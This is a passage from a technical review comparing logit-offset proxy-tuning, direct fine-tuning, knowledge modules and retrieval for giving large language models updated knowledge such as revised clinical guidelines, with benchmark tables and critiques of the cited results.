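The formula has two terms because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The program tries strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. A higher strength always moves the combined model further from the large one, so in effect the program raises the strength until the large model has moved about as far as the small one did.

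The invented example below has two possible answers, and training raised the small model's probability for one of them from 50% to 90%. The table shows how the resulting logit offset affects that answer in four large models.

| Large model alone | With strength 1 | Strength the rule chooses | With that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 | 90% |
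| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0 | 99.9% |

The last row shows why the assumption is doubtful when the large model already knows the material. Direct tuning might barely change a model that starts at 90%. The rule instead requires a shift as big as the small model's, which no strength up to 2 can produce here, so it gives the maximum. A strength of 2 does no harm to this pair of answers, but it doubles any unhelpful change that training made to other tokens.

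On arithmetic problems, Fan and colleagues found that the strength varied between its lower and upper limits. They interpret high values as marking steps where the large model needs more of the expert's skill, but at some of those steps the large model could equally have agreed with the expert already.

The rule can help with outdated facts. In the hardest of the earlier drug examples, it would set the strength to 1.3 and raise the new drug's probability from 27% to 62%. But it depends only on how far the probabilities move, not on whether they move towards the truth. In the second row of the table, the result is 50% whether the large model's preferred answer is out of date or correct.

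### Results with one expert

Fan and colleagues used Llama-2 13B as the large model and took their experts from two small models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and Llama-2 with 7 billion. They compared their rule with a fixed strength of 1 on five tests. They scored summaries of news articles by their overlap with reference summaries.

| | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Summaries | MMLU | Average |
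|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B alone | 6.90 | 46.13 | 36.44 | 8.94 | 51.25 | 29.93 |
| 1.1B expert alone | 12.51 | 29.01 | 33.66 | 14.22 | 37.26 | 25.33 |
| 13B with 1.1B offset, fixed | 16.91 | 31.48 | 48.74 | 13.23 | 39.88 | 30.05 |
| 13B with 1.1B offset, varying | 18.27 | 37.05 | 53.81 | 14.48 | 48.32 | 34.39 |
| 7B expert alone | 37.07 | 60.02 | 52.10 | 15.21 | 56.23 | 44.13 |
| 13B with 7B offset, fixed | 37.68 | 61.02 | 52.81 | 14.37 | 56.24 | 44.42 |
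| 13B with 7B offset, varying | 39.34 | 61.56 | 57.11 | 15.31 | 57.15 | 46.09 |
| 13B directly tuned | 47.23 | 61.93 | 56.36 | 15.50 | 57.94 | 47.79 |

The varying strength beat a fixed strength of 1 in all ten comparisons. It also beat fixed strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, so its advantage was not simply due to 1 being a bad choice of constant.

On TriviaQA, the 1.1B expert scored 33.66 and the large model 36.44, but together they reached 48.74 with a fixed offset strength and 53.81 with a varying one. The expert can't have supplied most of the extra correct answers, since it answered so few questions correctly on its own. As in Liu and colleagues' trivia test, the offset probably helped the large model put answers it had already learned into the short form required. On its own, the 7B expert scored 18 points higher than the 1.1B expert, but its offset raised the large model's score only 3 points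 further, so the expert's own knowledge made little difference here. Varying the strength clearly helped the large model use what it had already learned, but this test can't show whether it would help when the large model lacks the knowledge.

The 1.1B expert lowered the large model's scores on the two tests where the large model was much better than the expert. On TruthfulQA, the score fell from 46.13 to 31.48 with the fixed strength and to 37.05 with the varying one. On MMLU, it fell from 51.25 to 39.88 with the fixed strength and to 48.32 with the varying one. Fan and colleagues' rule for varying the strength reduced the losses, but a rule that detected where the expert was weaker would have kept the strength near zero on these questions.

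They report that their method closes 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning with the 7B expert, but this figure is the method's average score divided by the directly tuned model's. By the same calculation, the large model alone would already close 63%. If we subtract the large model's own score first, the varying strength closed 90% of the gap with the 7B expert, compared with 81% for the fixed strength. With the 1.1B expert it closed 25%, compared with less than 1%. (The averages in the table come from the five scores. For the two 1.1B combinations, Fan and colleagues print slightly higher averages that don't match their own scores.)

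Searching for a strength at each word adds little time once three models are running. On one GPU, generating 1,000 responses took 158 seconds with a fixed offset from the 7B expert and 166 seconds with a varying one. The directly tuned 13B model took 60 seconds. Training on 1,000 examples took 588 seconds for the 7B expert and 1,176 seconds for the 13B model. For every 1,000 training examples, slower generation therefore cancels the time saved in training after about 5,500 responses. The method makes most sense for an organisation that lacks the memory to train the large model.

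### Several experts at once

A hospital group might want separate experts for cardiology notes and radiology reports. Fan and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with four 7B experts, one for each of the first four tests, and held out MMLU, which no expert had trained for. The program uses only one expert at each token to keep the search short.

| Test | 13B alone | Matching expert alone | 13B with all four experts |
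|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6.89 | 37.07 | 34.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.13 | 56.42 | 42.25 |
| TriviaQA | 36.50 | 52.10 | 22.48 |
| Summaries | 8.94 | 15.21 | 10.52 |
| MMLU | 51.25 | None | 51.31 |

Arithmetic performance held up well, but the TriviaQA score was 14 points lower than the untouched large model's. Fan and colleagues report that the method reached 86.3% of the score of a 13B model tuned on all four tasks together. The untouched model reaches 83.0% of that score, so the four experts closed only 19% of the gap between the two models.

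The trivia expert was still useful, since the same large model scored 57.11 when this expert alone supplied the offset. On their own, the other three experts did poorly on trivia. The arithmetic expert scored 20.41, the summary expert 0.19 and the chat model used for TruthfulQA 0.17. The last two scores probably reflect exact-match scoring more than a lack of knowledge, because the untuned 7B model scored 36.7. The wrong expert can also spoil an answer by changing only one word. If it makes the answer begin with "The", the rest will probably continue as a sentence, which is unlikely to match the expected answer exactly.

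The formula makes the program likely to pick the wrong expert. With several experts, the program sums the squared differences for all of them, and the sum is smallest when the large model moves by about the average of the experts' shifts. Any expert whose offset can move the large model that far will score well, whether or not it suits the question. Choosing the wrong expert therefore probably explains most of the fall, although the averaging also changes the strength when the program picks the right one. Fan and colleagues attribute the poor result to conflicts between tasks and don't report how often each expert was used on trivia. They do show the choices for one abstract algebra question, where the arithmetic expert had the most influence.

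It would be simpler to train one expert on all the material. Fan and colleagues trained a 7B model on the four tasks together, and it scored 51.54 on TriviaQA, nearly matching the specialist, but they didn't test its offset on the large model.

Another remedy is to learn the weight from examples, as *CombLM* did for averaging. *TARo* (2026) trains a small network that takes both models' logits as input and sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each token. It mixes in a reward model, which judges how good a response is, instead of a domain expert. But if trained on correct clinical text, the same kind of network could learn that the expert is more reliable on drug names than on arithmetic, which a rule based on distance can't learn.

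### Passing text instead of probabilities

*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) passes text between the models instead of probabilities. Lee and colleagues prompt the large model to write several pieces of knowledge relevant to a question, such as facts or reasoning steps, and to give a confidence for each. They discard the pieces with low confidence and train the small model to answer from the question and the remaining text. Since the large model only has to return text, the method works with closed services and needs no shared vocabulary. An organisation can also change its large model without retraining the small one, as Lee and colleagues showed by training a small model on text from Llama and then using it with ChatGPT.

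For each question, the program multiplies the confidences for the pieces of knowledge and for the large model's answer. If the product is high enough, the program keeps that answer. Otherwise it passes the question to the small model. In Lee and colleagues' first example, the question is where one can find a wealth of information. The confidences of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.87 multiply to 0.70, so the program keeps the large model's answer, a library. In the second example, the question is whether a Pict would be confused by Old English. The confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.82 multiply to 0.46, so the small model answers.

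*KnowProxy*, Papernotes' summary of the paper, gives average accuracies on nine tests of reasoning and common knowledge, with Llama-3.2-3B as the large model and Llama-3.2-1B as the small one.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model alone, reasoning step by step | 73.1% |
| Small model alone, tuned | 73.0% |
| Proxy-tuning | 71.9% |
| Averaging, as in *CombLM* | 74.3% |
| KnowProxy | 78.2% |
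| Large model, directly tuned | 81.6% |

Proxy-tuning did slightly worse than the tuned small model alone, while KnowProxy beat it by 5 points. However, deciding when to use the small model accounts for only a small part of KnowProxy's advantage. With ChatGPT as the large model, accuracy on four of the tests averaged 81.0% with the confidence rule and 80.2% when the small model answered everything, and the scores were identical on two of them. When the small model wasn't trained to use the text, the average fell to 75.1%.

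This method also passes knowledge in the opposite direction from an offset. The large model supplies the knowledge, and the small model learns to apply it. If the large model has no knowledge of a new drug, it will write about older ones. The small model could name the new drug only if it had learned about it in training, and even then it would have to go against the text in its prompt.

### Adding knowledge only when the model seems unsure

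Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, store new knowledge in thousands of tiny modules. Each module is a small set of added weights trained on one Wikipedia passage of about 100 words, a paraphrase of it, and three questions and answers drawn from it. As the model writes, the program measures how uncertain it is about the next token by the entropy of its probabilities:

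$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

When the entropy exceeds 2.0, a keyword search finds the three passages that best match the text so far, and the program adds their modules to the model. The modules stay in place until the entropy next crosses the threshold. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, a value of 2.0 corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

The program attaches the modules only to the model's last layer. They change the scores for the next token, as an offset does, without changing the model's earlier processing of the text, so the program can reuse those calculations. But the modules require access to the large model's weights, which an offset does not, so they can't be used with closed services. A hospital group could use them if it runs an open model but can't afford to train all of it.

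With Llama-3.2-1B, the modules scored higher on all four 300-question tests than a single set of added weights trained on every passage.

| Test | One set of weights for all passages | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | 21.7% | 24.7% |
| HotpotQA | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| StrategyQA | 55.3% | 56.7% |

The gains on HotpotQA and trivia are about 30 questions each, too many to be chance, while the other two gains are within the margin of error. Keeping each passage's knowledge separate and choosing it by topic therefore seems to help. The value of waiting until the model is uncertain is less clear, and Yue and colleagues report that the method works across a range of thresholds. Their main results also omit the model without modules. The passages come from a Wikipedia collection that researchers were already using in 2020, and both tested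 models are from 2024, so much of this text was probably in their pretraining data.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

KnowProxy and the modules both use the large model's uncertainty as a sign that it lacks knowledge, so they can miss cases where it gives a high probability to an outdated answer. In the earlier example, where the large model gives the old drug 98%, the entropy is only 0.09. Even a tie between the old drug and the new one gives 0.69, far below Yue and colleagues' threshold. The first word of a sentence can easily exceed that threshold, even when no fact depends on it, because many openings are acceptable. This may help by accident, since it can load the relevant module before the model reaches the drug's name.

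*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two errors about facts that have changed since a model's training, such as who holds an office. "Stale recall" is naming a former holder of the office, and "confabulation" is naming someone who never held it. A stale answer may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, so the model can be confident in it. Revising a guideline after training doesn't lower that confidence.

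Models can also be highly confident in invented answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they reason about a question. Confidence was highest for hallucinated answers, at 0.837 before reasoning and 0.758 after, and lowest for failures of reasoning. When the models lacked the knowledge, they often started out uncertain and became less confident after answering. A hospital could therefore use uncertainty to find some gaps in knowledge, but it would miss the confidently invented answers, which are the errors it would most want to catch.

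*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they know the right one, and that many of these errors recur across settings. *HACK* (2025) therefore measures certainty and knowledge separately. When a model is confidently wrong about something it knows, a modest offset might be enough to bring out the right answer, but a program that adds the offset only when the model is uncertain would not add it.

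Fan and colleagues' rule sets the strength by how much training changed the small model, so the large model's confidence can't switch the offset off. But like a fixed strength, the rule treats errors and corrections alike.

A hospital group knows which guidelines changed and when, information that neither model's probabilities contain. It could use a keyword search, the method Yue and colleagues use to select modules, to identify questions about revised guidelines, then raise the offset strength for those questions and keep it low for others. To test this, researchers could train an expert on revised guidelines mixed with a few deliberate errors about unrevised ones. They could then count the corrections and errors that appear in the large model's answers when the strength is fixed, set by Fan and colleagues' rule, or set by the keyword search.

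## What the small model learns in training, compared with direct tuning and retrieval

When a fact is missing from the large model's answers, either the offset was too weak or the expert never learned the fact in a usable form. In Liu and colleagues' news test, for example, the expert learned fairly little from its articles.

Researchers can use the margin identity to tell the two failures apart. At the position where the large model gives its answer, they would measure the margin between the right answer and a plausible wrong one in both small models. If the expert's margin for a new fact is no higher than the small base model's, the training failed. If the margin has risen but the large model still answers wrongly, the offset was too small to overcome the large model's own margin in favor of the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't make this comparison for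 their test.

### The form of the training text

Zhao and colleagues began with two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, they trained versions of the model to write in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched the responses to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the other, they trained the model on Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, going through the text 40 times. It then correctly answered only 11% of exam-style questions about those events, such as what the heat index was in a Philippine town on a particular day.

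These experiments differ in more than whether they taught a tone or facts. A tone is a single thing to learn, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and were in a different format from the test questions. To separate these influences, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models and gave each one six kinds of test. They varied the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, the kind of fact, its subject and the format of the training text. They used about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact. They kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt.

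Question-and-answer pairs were the best or nearly the best training format on every test except reasoning. Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst, and they did worse than question-and-answer pairs even when the test was filling in a blank in an article. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, even though the training text grew in proportion. Results differed little between facts about real subjects, invented subjects and the model's own persona.

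Numbers were harder to learn than names and categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact number wrong, such as 912 donors instead of 578. An expert that has learned only the rough size of a dose would raise the logits of several plausible doses, so its offset would do little to help the large model choose between them.

Guidelines and clinical notes would therefore be a poor format for teaching facts to a hospital group's expert, so the group should probably add questions and answers written from the same material. But these experiments used small datasets, so the results may not hold for continued pretraining.

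### Training on unfamiliar facts

Ghosal and colleagues found that training on obscure facts works less well than training on well-known ones. They took questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them by how popular the subject was, so both halves taught the same three answers. On questions with other answers, models trained on the popular subjects scored 44.5% and models trained on the obscure ones scored 37.4%. The model scored 20.1% before this training, so even the obscure facts helped, probably by teaching it how to answer. On history questions from MMLU, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half of the data and 58.8% after training on all of it.

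Their explanation is that obscure facts teach a shortcut. A model that has learned almost nothing about Edwin Wallock can still reduce its training error by answering "actor" whenever someone asks about an occupation. It then pays less attention to the person's name. In a simplified one-layer model, Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can hide facts the model has stored. If $S$ is the strength of the stored link between a subject and its answer, the model answers wrongly once

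$$\text{attention to the subject} \le \frac{d}{S}$$

where $d$ is a constant. The condition is easiest to meet when $S$ is small, so weakly stored facts disappear first. Training on well-known facts pushes attention back towards the name.

All of these facts had appeared in pretraining, but later researchers found similar damage with new facts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with birth years, death years, universities and subjects of study. They taught a model with 1.5 billion weights about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about the invented people. When all the questions about one kind of fact, such as subjects of study, covered facts the model didn't know, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Its attention to the names also fell. Adding a small amount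 of known material late in training repaired much of the damage.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports training a 1.5-billion-weight model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned 94.6% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Without the new facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused more forgetting as their number grew, while a million facts about random codes caused almost none. New drug names often resemble old ones, so an expert trained on them may be especially prone to this kind of forgetting. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that also found more factual errors in long answers.

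An offset can pass these losses on to the large model, whose output can then contain the expert's new mistakes until the user switches the offset off.

Small models may also be the most easily damaged by fine-tuning. *MIXSD* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts with a gentler method, in which the model writes its own training answers. For each token, the method randomly uses the model's predictions either with the fact in the prompt or without it, which keeps the answers close to the model's usual wording. In the table, the two options are equally likely, and general ability is an average over tests of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge.

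| Model | Training | New facts recalled | Correct with facts in the prompt | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% | 100% | 56.5% |
| | Ordinary | 99% | 9% | 14.3% |
| | Gentler | 97% | 79% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0% | 98% | 72.2% |
| | Ordinary | 100% | 77% | 46.1% |
| | Gentler | 97% | 98% | 72.4% |

After ordinary training, the smaller model kept about a quarter of its general ability, while the larger one kept almost two-thirds. Part of the loss may come from training on short answers, which can teach a model to skip the working that mathematics problems need. An offset could transfer that habit too. The smaller model also became very bad at using facts in its prompt, so adding an offset to a system that retrieves documents could cause problems.

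### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on the same sentence in two formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact.

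The researchers graded each answer strictly, on whether it answered the question, and leniently, on whether it at least stated the relevant fact. A model might pass only the lenient grading by correctly stating zorvathine's melting point but failing to conclude that a zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated sentences, but only 3 or 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

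They then taught a 4-billion-weight model twenty facts, one after another. By the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if it had trained on repeated sentences and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. Retention depended mostly on the format of the later lessons. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Its accuracy on the first fact was then 44% to 48% if the later lessons were varied and 8% to 9% if they were repetitive, regardless of how it had learned the first fact.

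In 54 cases after repetitive training, the model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it, but the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Because an offset works on probabilities, an expert that answers every question wrongly might still help a large model that has begun to write a similar sentence. It would probably help less if the large model used different wording. No one appears to have tested this.

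### Continued pretraining on later events

Two larger-scale studies from 2026 measured what models learn from new text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. A higher-quality slice of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a slice of 40 billion. The table shows how answers to questions about later news changed, as a percentage of all questions.

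| Model | True/false: wrong to right | True/false: right to wrong | Multiple choice: wrong to right | Multiple choice: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

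Many of these changes may come from guessing. A model that guessed on every true/false question both times would change 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. The net changes are therefore more informative, and they range from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.2.

Even the net gains may not reflect knowledge of the events. On true/false questions about earlier news, OLMo2-7B gained 16.7 points, more than on later news. The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too. The average gain across all six was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main set of later questions. Öncel and colleagues use this result to argue that the models did not simply memorise pages. The training text couldn't have reported those events, so much of the improvement probably came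 from better background knowledge or better question-answering skills. An offset from such an expert could raise a news score for the same reasons.

General ability hardly changed, with the average over thirteen other tests staying within 0.01 of its original value for every model. The researchers think repetition helped protect older knowledge, because most of the web addresses in the new text had appeared in earlier collections.

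Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, got less encouraging results when they trained three models on a narrower collection of 9,171 recently revised Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. Perplexity fell steadily, but recall rose and fell from one pass through the text to the next. The models learned little about rarely mentioned subjects. Unrelated abilities declined from the first pass unless the researchers held the model so close to its original predictions that it learned almost nothing. When they trained the smallest model for 100 passes on the 100 main pages, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

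A hospital group should therefore decide when to stop training by testing the expert model on questions, because falling perplexity won't show when the model begins to forget. The group could also mix general text into the clinical material.

### Retrieving documents instead

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the large model's prompt. The model doesn't need to have learned the facts, but the search must find the right passage and the model must use it.

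Mousavi and colleagues compared retrieval with training on the same revised pages. They counted a person or place as covered if the model's answers contained, on average, at least 60% of the words in the reference answers. The table shows how many of the 100 people and places each model covered.

| Model | Original model | Best point in training | Retrieval from all pages | Given the right page |
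|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 17 | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 43 | 51 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 23 | 39 | 52 |

Retrieval did better than training for both Llama models. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that retrieval matches or exceeds training throughout, but by this count training did better for OLMo. The comparison also favoured training, because the best checkpoint was chosen after the scores were known. Giving the model the right page worked best in every case, so better search would help retrieval.

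A model may also fail to use what the search finds. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented consistent histories of elections, disasters and sporting events between 2030 and 2035. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 17.1% across three retrieval systems designed for updating knowledge, because it declined to answer 72.5% of the questions even with relevant facts available, possibly because they were about the 2030s. Training models on invented news articles and on pairs of good and bad answers raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. The trained models did best on every type of question when they also received ten retrieved facts, so an organisation can combine training with retrieval.

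### Questions that need several new facts

Direct tuning can teach a model individual facts without teaching it to combine them. A doctor, for example, might need to combine the facts that a new drug depends on a certain enzyme and that a patient's existing medicine blocks that enzyme. Zhao and colleagues' models often failed to use a fact in a longer chain of reasoning even when they could state it in reply to a direct question.

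Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, found the same problem in a 72-billion-weight model. They trained it on manuals and other documents for JP1, a Hitachi software product, and tested it on ten difficult customer questions. The trained model did as well without help as the untrained model did with the relevant facts in its prompt. But it succeeded in only 39% of its attempts, and supplying the conclusions that follow from the facts raised its score. On a larger set of 20 questions, a JP1 expert judged 10 of the trained model's answers useful, compared with 7 when the untrained model used retrieval, but this difference is too small to show which method is better.

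Retrieval puts all the facts together in the prompt, provided the search finds them. An offset would have to bring out each fact as the large model writes its reasoning. If it succeeds 70% of the time with each of three facts, and the successes are independent, all three appear in 34% of answers. Once the facts are in the text, the large model can combine them using its own reasoning ability, which may be an advantage over a small expert working alone. None of these studies tested an offset on questions that require combining several facts.

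### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to compare an offset, direct tuning and retrieval on facts that the large model lacks. Liu and colleagues compared offsets with direct tuning on trivia and code, and Fan and colleagues did so on standard tasks, but neither group included retrieval. Cao and colleagues compared their memory method with a nearest-neighbour search, but didn't include an offset. *One for All* (2025) describes a way to update facts in several large models by editing one small model, but it ensembles the models instead of subtracting a small base model's logits. Because these studies used different models and questions, we can't rank the three methods by comparing scores across studies.

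In their news test, Liu and colleagues did not compare logit offsets with retrieval or with a directly tuned GPT-3.5. Retrieval would have taken little extra work to include, because they had already found ten articles for each question and could have put the most relevant passages in GPT-3.5's prompt.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an offset from a model trained on new material, in *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion*. They used small models with continued pretraining on languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, added the resulting offsets to larger instruction-tuned models, and averaged the scores across languages.

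| Large model | Specialist's size | Large model alone | Specialist alone | With offset | With adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 24.8 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 30.6 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.5B | 34.4 | 30.7 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 7B | 23.2 | 33.6 | 31.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4B | 45.6 | 31.0 | 44.3 | 48.0 |

In every row, the ordinary offset did worse than the better of the two models alone. The specialists had learned something useful, because different weights on the same three models produced better results. The adjusted version uses the scores

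$$u\,s_{\text{large}} + v\,s_{\text{expert}} + (1-u-v)\,s_{\text{small base}}$$

Ordinary proxy-tuning sets both $u$ and $v$ to 1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead tried values from 0.1 to 1 and chose the pair that gave the prompt the lowest perplexity. The best-scoring pairs usually gave the specialist more weight than the large model.

Reducing the large model's weight could also help with outdated facts. In the hardest of the earlier drug examples, setting $u$ to 0.5 and leaving $v$ at 1 would raise the new drug's probability from 27% to 62%. But it would weaken the large model's correct preferences just as much. The language tests mostly measured translation, reading and reasoning, so they don't show how well either version transfers new facts.

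### Access and running cost

The three methods need different access to the large model. In the table, the large model has 70 billion weights and the small ones have 7 billion each.

| Method | Access to the large model | What the organisation trains | Weights used per generated token | To revise a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Scores for the vocabulary at every step | Small model | 84 billion | Retrain the small model |
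| Direct tuning | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | Large model | 70 billion | Retrain the large model |
| Retrieval | Text only | Nothing | 70 billion | Replace the document |

An offset requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones for every token, so its computing cost relative to the large model alone is roughly

$$\frac{N_{\text{large}} + 2N_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}}}$$

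where $N$ is the number of weights. That is 1.2 for this pair, but about 2.1 if the large model has only 13 billion weights. All three models also have to fit in memory.

Retrieval adds computation in proportion to the length of the passages. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, its answer has 300 and the retrieved passages have 2,000. By the same rough count, retrieval takes six times as much computation as the directly tuned model, while the offset takes 1.2 times as much. The difference in waiting time is usually smaller, because a program can process prompt tokens together but must generate the answer one token at a time.

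Logit offsets may be impossible to use with a closed service, whatever their cost, because they require the large model's output probabilities, which Lee and colleagues describe as "often inaccessible or unstable". Retrieval works with any service that accepts a long enough prompt, but the hospital group would have to send passages from its private documents to the provider. If the group runs the large model itself, it can keep those passages in-house and update them on the day a guideline changes.
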